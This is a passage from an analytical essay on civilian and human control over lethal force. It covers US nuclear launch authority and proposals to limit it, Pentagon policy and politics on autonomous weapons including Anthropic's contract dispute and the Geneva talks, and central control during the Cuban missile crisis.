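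One such choice is how certain the planners want to be of destroying a target. In a simple hypothetical case, each weapon has an even chance of reaching its target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* weapons arrives is then 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Two weapons give 75 per cent, the minimum that Eisenhower approved, but 95 per cent requires five. Unredacted reports that SIOP-62 set a 95 per cent standard for targets that directly threatened the United States. A president could read his own guidance and a summary of his options without learning that such a standard had more than doubled the number of weapons.

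Secrecy made these choices hard to find. In September 1961, after Kennedy's briefing on SIOP-63, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested keeping the papers in the Pentagon's war room when the president was not using them. He wrote that they were extremely sensitive and changed often, and that someone could deliver them to the White House in a few minutes, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. His reasons were sound, but the arrangement also made it harder for the president's staff to study the plan. Presidents also leave after four or eight years, so the planners, who keep the list, can wait for the next directive.

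*Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that when one person has the power to launch, whoever supplies that person's information and criteria for deciding has enormous influence. The Cheney review suggests that civilians can reduce this influence if they have full access to the plan and enough time, but they cannot do so during an attack. Knight-Boyle reports that Strategic Command can now devise a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one that uses hundreds of weapons for new purposes. A president who wanted a large attack in a crisis would therefore have to choose one that planners had already prepared.

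### From the order to the launch

Most safeguards on American nuclear weapons are meant to constrain people below the president. Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that past reforms, including the president's sole authority, were meant to stop rogue commanders and prevent mistakes by weapons crews. The launch procedure reflects that purpose.

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase known as the *football*, which holds communications equipment and a book of strike plans. President Carter complained that the book was too complicated to use quickly, and officials reduced it to a simpler list that one of President Clinton's military aides compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". If satellites or radars detect an attack, advisers join the president on a conference call, though some might be impossible to reach, and he may ignore those who do join.

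To give an order, the president contacts a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon, and reads out a code from a plastic card called the *biscuit*. The code proves that he is the president but does not unlock any weapon. The command centre then sends the crews a message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes they need to unlock the missiles. The crews check the message against cards in their own safes. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about 15, according to Knight-Boyle.

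The authority to order an attack stays with the president. Several people must act to carry out the order, but none of them has a say in whether the attack is wise. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each, and any two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys. The six officers in the other three crews could refuse without stopping the launch. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, which compares procedures in the nuclear states, note that requiring two people to act together divides the ability to use nuclear weapons, so that no officer can launch a missile on his own initiative.

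The secretary of defense or another official would generally verify that a nuclear order came from the president, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*. This authentication establishes whether the order is genuine, but American procedure does not require anyone other than the president to agree to it.

Officers can stop a genuine presidential order only if it is unlawful, in which case they must refuse it. But military law lets them presume that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal", and lawyers have already reviewed the strikes in the president's book. An officer told to carry out one of those strikes might find it hard to call the order patently illegal, even if the president had a terrible reason for giving it.

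### Officials who feared the president

In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on a higher level of alert. He hoped to frighten Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate, but North Vietnam made no concessions. Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon* recounts that B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew over the Arctic. Nixon had told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam's leaders to believe he might do anything to stop the war, an idea he called the "Madman Theory". Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri found in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that senior officers carried out the alert without knowing its purpose.

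Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert was a bluff, and he gave no launch order. The alert still raised the risk of an accident or a Soviet misreading, for a purpose that one civilian had chosen. A law requiring a second person's consent to a launch would not have applied, because the alert did not involve one.

Five years later, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Schlesinger reportedly told military officials not to act on certain presidential orders without going through him or Kissinger, by then secretary of state. Nixon resigned without testing the instruction, and accounts differ on what it required. Kos and Gibbons write that officers were to stop "any emergency order coming from the president" until they had informed one of the two men. Knight-Boyle writes that they were to seek approval for a nuclear launch. Informing a secretary would have delayed the president's order, but requiring approval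 would have given two appointed officials a veto that no law allowed them.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee returned to the subject at a hearing in November 2017, after President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Peter Feaver distinguished between the military waking the president to report an attack and the president waking the military to order one. In the second case, he said, Trump would need many people to cooperate, and their questions would slow him down. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, also testified. The testimony did not reassure Wellerstein (2019), whose essay *NC3 Decision Making* is about whether one person or a group should control nuclear weapons. On his reading, the military treated the matter narrowly, as a question about the law of war, and had no formal procedure for a president who insisted. Senator Ed Markey objected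 to "trusting the generals to be a check on the President".

On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke to Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, about the safeguards on a nuclear launch. *Peril* (2021), a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he also gathered senior officers in the Pentagon to go over the launch procedure. Milley reminded them that only the president could order a strike, but added that he was also part of the procedure and that they must follow it "no matter what you're told". He asked each of them to confirm that they understood.

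Milley also called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence reports suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. He later told senators that he had been certain Trump did not intend to attack China, and that the secretary of defense had directed him to tell the Chinese so.

### An officer who slows the order

An officer is applying rules that civilians made when asking whether an order is authentic, which strike the president wants and what has happened to justify it. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that whoever received an unexpected order should say "we need more information" rather than "no", and should bring the president's advisers onto the call. If the president answers the questions and repeats a lawful order, the decision is still his, but an officer who keeps asking in the hope that the president will give up has taken it away from him.

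Wellerstein sees a contradiction in relying on such officers, since a system that expects the armed forces to veto a president arguably violates civilian control. He also suspects that they would hesitate to veto an order except in the most extreme circumstances. He finds the usual example, a president who goes mad and orders an attack out of the blue, misleading because a president who responds recklessly to a real crisis, with aggressive advisers urging him on, is more plausible and harder to resist. Lewis and Tertrais likewise expect that forces might carry out even an irrational order during a crisis.

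Schlesinger's instruction would have violated the president's authority if, as one version reports, it required approval from him or Kissinger, even though both men were civilians. Whether Milley did the same depends on what he meant. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, points out that the chairman advises the president but commands no forces. In a memorandum to Congress in September 2021, Milley agreed that he was outside the chain of command by law, but said that presidential directive placed him in a "chain of communication" so that the president would be fully informed. He was enforcing existing rules if he wanted only to be on the call, but claiming a power he did not have if he meant that officers should hold a valid order until he joined. His reported words fit both readings.

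### A second person's consent

Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, defends sole authority, citing Alexander Hamilton's argument in *The Federalist* that directing a war requires "the exercise of power by a single hand". To Trachtenberg, civilian control means that a single elected civilian can act promptly. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the Constitution provides for transferring the president's powers to the vice-president if the president becomes unable to do the job.

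The Twenty-fifth Amendment is a poor remedy for a reckless order. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet must declare the president unable to serve, and if he disputes it, two-thirds of both houses of Congress must agree. This procedure might work for a president who has had a stroke, but it would be slow against a healthy president about to make a terrible decision.

Wellerstein argues that requiring two civilians to agree before nuclear weapons are used would still be civilian control. The need for speed is a better argument for giving one person sole authority, but it applies mainly to retaliation against an incoming attack. He also takes seriously the danger that an enemy might try to disable a two-person system by killing one of the officials, and he proposes a rule that would return authority to one person in circumstances specified beforehand.

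The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, the proposal with the longest record in Congress, would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war. Members reintroduced it in the House in 2025 after earlier versions had failed to pass. Congress last declared war in 1942, so in practice the bill would come close to banning first use. But once Congress had declared war, the president would again decide alone, and he would be most likely to consider nuclear weapons in a major war.

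Participants in a discussion that CSIS summarised in 2020 worried that limits on the president could delay a response to an imminent attack and make American promises to allies less credible. The worry about allies is stronger, because a bill restricting first use would still let the president retaliate but could restrict a nuclear response to a large conventional attack on an ally, which American policy leaves open. Scholars also disagree about whether Congress may impose such limits. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), a law article, argues that Congress may write rules for nuclear use. Lewis and Tertrais are unconvinced by bills that give Congress part of the decision, and note that Congress has avoided even its existing responsibility to declare war.

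In the 2021 editorial to which Trachtenberg was replying, Bloomberg's editors proposed a different check. Before a pre-emptive nuclear strike, the secretary of defense would certify that the order was authentic, and the attorney general would review whether it was legal. The certification would add another authentication, but neither official would judge whether the strike was wise. The president appoints both officials and could dismiss them, although that would take time and alert others to the plan.

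Lewis and Tertrais propose that Congress require the president, if time allows, to consult at least the vice-president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, none of whom would have a veto. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard countries that decide collectively, among which they count Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, as less credible. This finding is only mildly reassuring, because none of those countries has had to make the decision under nuclear attack, and a prime minister may still have the legal power to decide alone.

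Thirty-one members of Congress asked President Biden in 2021 to consider changing the nuclear launch procedure. They suggested that a council of members take part in deliberations about first use. But in its 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy, the Pentagon reaffirmed that only the president has the authority to order a launch.

In November 2025, Kos and Gibbons suggested that a few members of Congress could join the deliberations if a president considered using nuclear weapons first and no attack was imminent. They say their study takes no side in the wider debate. They also conclude that no president has seriously contemplated first use against a nuclear-armed state, but this is hard to reconcile with the White House discussions of a limited strike on the Soviet Union during the 1961 Berlin crisis.

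Under the proposal, the president could listen to the members of Congress and still order the strike. The members would also depend on military planners for their options, as Nixon did when the smallest attack available to him used 1,750 weapons. They could help the president decide more carefully only if someone had prepared better options in peacetime.

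## Three views on delegating force to machines

By the time a president orders a nuclear attack, planners have already settled most of what it will involve. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon also settles much of an attack in advance, since the weapon can then select and engage targets by itself. People disagree about how much a person must still decide. Some want a person to approve every use of lethal force. Others would let a commander set limits of place, time and type of target, and let a machine act within them. A third group expects the speed of war and the progress of rival armies to make fully autonomous weapons necessary.

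### Approval, limits and speed

The case for human approval rests largely on the law of war, which requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Software may recognise a missile launcher parked beside a bus, but someone has to judge whether destroying the launcher justifies killing the passengers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. An operator who doesn't know this cannot make that judgement about the actual attack. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, objects on principle and has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

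The leading campaigners ask for less than human approval of every shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. Neither proposal would necessarily forbid a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

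People who favour limits set in advance think a commander can exercise judgement before activating the weapon. He might send a drone over an area of desert for an hour to destroy any air-defence radar that switches on, knowing that only the enemy has such radars there. His knowledge becomes less reliable as the area and duration grow. If objects the software could mistake for a target appear at a steady rate per square kilometre per hour, doubling both the area and the duration quadruples the number of possible mistakes. A commander who sets loose limits may therefore delegate much more than he realises.

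Supporters of full autonomy argue that a side whose weapons wait for approval may lose to an enemy whose weapons find and attack targets in seconds. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, claims that competitors are already deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though the public text gives no examples. The enemy can also jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

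Jamming is a better argument for automatic steering than for automatic target selection, because an operator can choose a target before losing contact with the drone. Speed also matters less in some attacks. A fuel depot will still be there after an hour's discussion, and even a mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for several minutes. Speed matters most in defence, where the enemy chooses when to attack and the defender must respond before the weapon arrives.

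### Machines that already fire by themselves

Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a separate order for each one. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic and can switch it off.

Navies accepted this because a crew may not have time to approve every shot. In a hypothetical attack, if a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears 24 kilometres away, the crew has 80 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot could deal with eight missiles at most, even if the gun needed no time to fire. If the missiles were three times as fast, the operator would have about 27 seconds, enough for two approvals. More operators would help, but an enemy could also send more missiles.

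Armed forces were delegating such decisions to human crews long before they could delegate them to computers. An air-defence commander tells missile batteries when they may fire by setting one of three conditions for a given area and period. The orders work differently for aircraft that the crew has identified as hostile and for aircraft that it cannot identify:

| Order | Hostile aircraft | Unidentified aircraft |
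|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order |
| Weapons tight | Fire | Do not fire, except in self-defence |
| Weapons free | Fire | Fire |

An airliner whose identification equipment has failed is fairly safe under "weapons tight" but in great danger under "weapons free". A commander who orders "weapons free" has accepted that danger before anyone sees the airliner. Commanders normally give that order only where they expect no friendly or civilian traffic.

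These orders show that delegation within limits is an old practice, but crews and machines apply limits differently. A crew under "weapons free" may notice that an aircraft is climbing slowly along a commercial route and hold fire. A machine will factor in the route only if its designers programmed it to. If they made a mistake, every copy of the machine will probably repeat it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

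The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It wanted to reduce the chance of failures that might lead to "unintended engagements", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The current public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

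Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a specific group of them, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent against a tank column that the operator has selected is semi-autonomous, while one sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. The Ukrainian and Russian drones that steer themselves at the end of their flight are semi-autonomous by this test if a person chose the target.

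A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and decide when to fire, provided the operator selects what to attack. Despite these definitions, Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" still has no agreed meaning, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions.

The best-known requirement is that both types be designed to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. Its more concrete conditions include realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and controls that let trained operators switch functions off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must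 stop or request further instructions from the operator.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second, so two of the three reviewers are civilians each time. The reviewers examine the kind of weapon and its intended use, and commanders later decide where and when to use it.

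Four categories do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

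The exemptions for defence fit the argument from speed fairly well. They are also narrower than they may look, because a commander would need specific approval to target people with an exempt gun. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review for "urgent military need", and the directive does not define that phrase either.

The directive excludes mines, cyber operations and systems that are not weapons. It therefore appears not to cover software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, even though that software may strongly influence which people and buildings the armed forces attack.

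### Human judgment and meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments prefer a different standard, *meaningful human control*. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. It has no agreed legal definition, but its supporters usually want the people using a weapon to understand how it will behave in the circumstances of the attack, to have time to intervene, and to be accountable for the result.

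A commander could satisfy a requirement for "appropriate" judgement by thinking carefully before activating a weapon, even if nobody could influence it afterwards. A requirement for meaningful control would rule out any attack that fell below a minimum level of human control, however careful the preparation. In the case of the drone searching a desert for radars, American reviewers might find the commander's judgement appropriate because he chose an empty area and a short period. A supporter of meaningful control might accept the drone for the same reasons, but would object if its software chose targets in ways the commander could not predict. The Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes the American standard as far short of what campaigners want.

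"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate" until someone lists what it requires. Governments can also choose phrases that leave them discretion. Under a policy it published in 2022, Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A British government could decide that setting limits in advance is enough involvement in some contexts, and so let AI select targets without formally changing that policy.

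### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

A new chapter in the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 forecasts that AI will initiate actions while a person monitors them. The chapter says "completely autonomous systems" may be needed because of the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI.

The doctrine also warns the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though NDTV notes that it does not supply any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use.

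A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the disputed chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is a forecast. The practice the official described is also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons if the right officials approve them, so officials could stop keeping a human in the loop without breaking the written rules.

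The Joint Staff attributed the revisions to several years of work on exercises, wargames and forecasts. The chapter is good evidence that military planners take full autonomy seriously, but it does not show that speed will require it. It does not authorise any weapon, and a new autonomous weapon would still need the reviews the directive requires unless an exemption or waiver applied.

### The order to rewrite the directive

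President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts respect the chain of command, which the White House defines as a succession of individuals through whom authority passes. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning someone can monitor what a system does and correct it. An autonomous weapon would meet that test if a person watched it and could stop it, so the memorandum does not require approval of each attack.

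A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that he feared the Pentagon, in a rapid rewrite, would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote that the existing directive helps ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, can be stopped and resist enemy interference. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead American forces to kill civilians or their own side.

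The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 26 September The Washington Post reported that the new directive was still not public, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. It still appeared to be unpublished in early December, so nobody outside the government can say with confidence what it will change. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy, but officials may no longer apply it.

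An October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) raises doubts about how closely the Pentagon follows its existing guidance. The GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects were weapons, and others processed surveillance or supported decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps staff follow the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

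Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way Directive 3000.09 is. Even so, people who want commanders to set the limits are relying on somebody to test each weapon and notice when its behavior changes. The audit suggests the Pentagon may not have enough staff to do this well.

### A command for autonomous warfare

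On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. He complained that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures for supporting it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He said he wanted to supply cheap drones and robots in large numbers alongside the expensive ships and aircraft the United States has traditionally bought.

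The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. She reports that a new combatant command must be authorised in law. But *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, holds that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. Either way, the Pentagon may need Congress to grant the special budget and purchasing powers it wants, and the Senate would have to confirm the commander. Support in Congress looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones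 For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The memo makes the command responsible for building and sustaining unmanned forces. It does not change who selects targets, and many of the drones the command buys may need a pilot. The command could still affect the argument over delegation. If its leaders expect superiors to judge them by how fast they deliver drones, they will have a reason to press for quicker reviews and more exemptions, much as the armies Snyder studied preferred war plans that suited them as organisations.

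### Anthropic and the limits on use

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplies its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, and turned to other companies.

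Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Only the first argument depends on how reliable the technology is. The company's limits did not prevent the military from using its models to help find targets. According to Segye Ilbo, The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

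A company can normally decide what to sell and on what terms, and it may know better than its customer how its product fails. If Anthropic states a limit before the Pentagon signs, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and the company has declined to take part without taking command of anything. This defence weakens if only a few companies make the best models and all impose the same limit. Their unelected executives would then in effect be deciding American military policy. They are civilians but not political leaders, so their veto would not be civilian control.

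A supplier that can switch off a system during a war has much more power than one that refuses a contract. NSPM-11 is meant to remove that power. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. Officials must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. Even someone who agrees with Anthropic about autonomous weapons can easily defend the rule against disabling systems, since soldiers could die if their equipment stopped working in battle.

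"Any lawful use" leaves open who decides what is lawful and what the law should forbid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* names the company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as possible answers. The executive branch now has the most influence, because Directive 3000.09 is its own policy, which it can rewrite without a vote. The general law of war still applies, but it does not ban autonomous weapons as such.

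Two preliminary court rulings addressed the government's treatment of Anthropic but left the larger question open. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law, partly because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Courts may be able to protect a company from punishment, but that protection does not require the government to accept the company's limits.

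Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations piece that Congress should set the limits. Unlike a contract or a directive, a law would bind the president and every supplier equally, and voters could hold someone responsible for it.

### What Congress has proposed

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of its annual defence bill. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the Pentagon's reviews into law. The bill also partly defines the standard. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon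 would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It called for an outright ban only on AI decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The requirement for supervision could still cause difficulty in war, because an operator cannot stop a drone that has lost radio contact, and jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy. Designers might have to make such a drone abandon its attack when the link fails, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link.

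The House Armed Services Committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, so the Senate rules may not survive negotiations between the two chambers. Liang also points out that the office that would check the weapons' performance faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. But the rules may have a better chance after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the Senate bill the rules are based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A president could still veto a bill he thought restricted him too much.

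### The talks in Geneva

International limits would bind governments as well as their suppliers. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

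In September 2026 a group of government experts negotiated the elements of a possible agreement. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for about 15 hours near the end. The final text reportedly no longer required that AI weapons work predictably and reliably, or that a person review AI-selected targets before an attack. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, so the account gives only the sources' side.

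The Post observed that American policy contains provisions similar to some of those removed. On reliability, Directive 3000.09 does require testing to show that weapons work as expected. But it does not require a person to review each target, so on that point the American position in Geneva would match American policy at home. A government may also accept a rule for its own forces but refuse to make it a treaty obligation, because it can change its policy whenever it likes.

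The treaty's members met again in November. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them, according to Mother Jones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC called the agreement a missed opportunity, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible.

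The conference created a process but no new limits, though Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee vote at the UN General Assembly. Those states could write a treaty outside the conference without waiting for consensus, as Canada and others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would not bind some of the states most able to build such weapons.

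## Whether central control held in the Cuban missile crisis

People who argue that civilian control prevents nuclear war most often cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff on several points and reached a settlement. But records and testimony that emerged decades later describe dangerous events that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ordered. The two leaders learned of some of these events only afterwards and may never have learned of others.

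On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and deliberated in secret for six days with a group of advisers known as the ExComm. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which took effect two days later. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. He also privately assured him that American Jupiter missiles would be removed from Turkey. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles.

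### Decisions that Kennedy and McNamara kept

On 16 October Kennedy expected to order at least a limited air strike. Secretary of State Dean Rusk presented the case for one on 17 October, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a collection of officials' notes and journals. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also supported a strike for a time, and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson never stopped supporting one. The civilian secretary of the navy, Fred Korth, joined Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, in opposing a blockade.

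Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued for the "blockade route" at a meeting on 20 October. The minutes in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) record that he wanted to stop more missiles from arriving and then negotiate the removal of those already in Cuba. He accepted that the United States might have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, feared that bombing would kill Soviet technicians and force Khrushchev to respond, with "no sure way of limiting conflict". The Joint Chiefs preferred an air strike. Kennedy chose the blockade only after several days of private argument. If he had been forced to decide on the first afternoon, he might well have ordered an attack.

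Running the blockade required closer supervision. On 23 October Kennedy worried that a fight might break out if a Soviet ship refused inspection, so McNamara went to the navy's operations room that evening to ask Anderson how his ships would stop one. In the best-known version of their argument, from Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), Anderson pointed to the manual of naval regulations and suggested that McNamara return to his office and let the navy run the blockade. Anderson later gave a milder account. Many books date the quarrel to 24 October. *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (Manthorpe, 2013) places some of the events that affected the two men's relationship in an intelligence room next to the operations room.

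The outcome of the quarrel between Defense Secretary McNamara and Admiral Anderson is better documented than the quarrel itself. By the night of 24 October, a warship that met a Soviet vessel had to contact Anderson, who would contact McNamara, before boarding. The next day the navy followed the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* without boarding it. On 26 October it instead boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, and on 27 October McNamara told it to avoid contact with the Soviet freighter *Grozny*. McNamara could control individual encounters because there were few of them and merchant ships move slowly.

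Kennedy was equally insistent about the Jupiters, nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey and Italy. He feared that Soviet forces might strike the bases in reprisal for an attack on Cuba, and that the crews would take this for the start of a general war and launch their missiles. On 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send new orders. Two days later Nitze reported that the Chiefs objected because their standing instructions already required presidential approval. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* quotes Kennedy's answer: "I don't think we ought to accept the Chiefs' word on that one, Paul."

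Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the order. The crews were not to fire without specific authorisation from the president, and American custodians were to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without it. McNamara had told the Chiefs that Kennedy also worried about "our angry allies" seizing the warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22*. The order depended on soldiers obeying it, because the coded locks Kennedy had requested that year were only beginning to reach Europe.

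Kennedy did not always choose the more cautious course. On 22 October an aide asked Gilpatric whether alert aircraft in Europe should carry hydrogen bombs, and Gilpatric said no. The Joint Chiefs appealed, and on 25 October Kennedy authorised the bombs.

When the U-2 went down over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy declined to retaliate at once, although the ExComm had agreed four days earlier that the United States would probably attack the responsible missile site. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, General Curtis LeMay of the air force opposed hitting a single site because the United States had "little to gain and a lot to lose", and General Earle Wheeler of the army agreed. But that afternoon the Chiefs had recommended preparing to invade Cuba, and bombing it by 29 October unless they had proof that Soviet crews were dismantling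 the missiles. The notes are a summary that a historian made from the transcripts in 1976.

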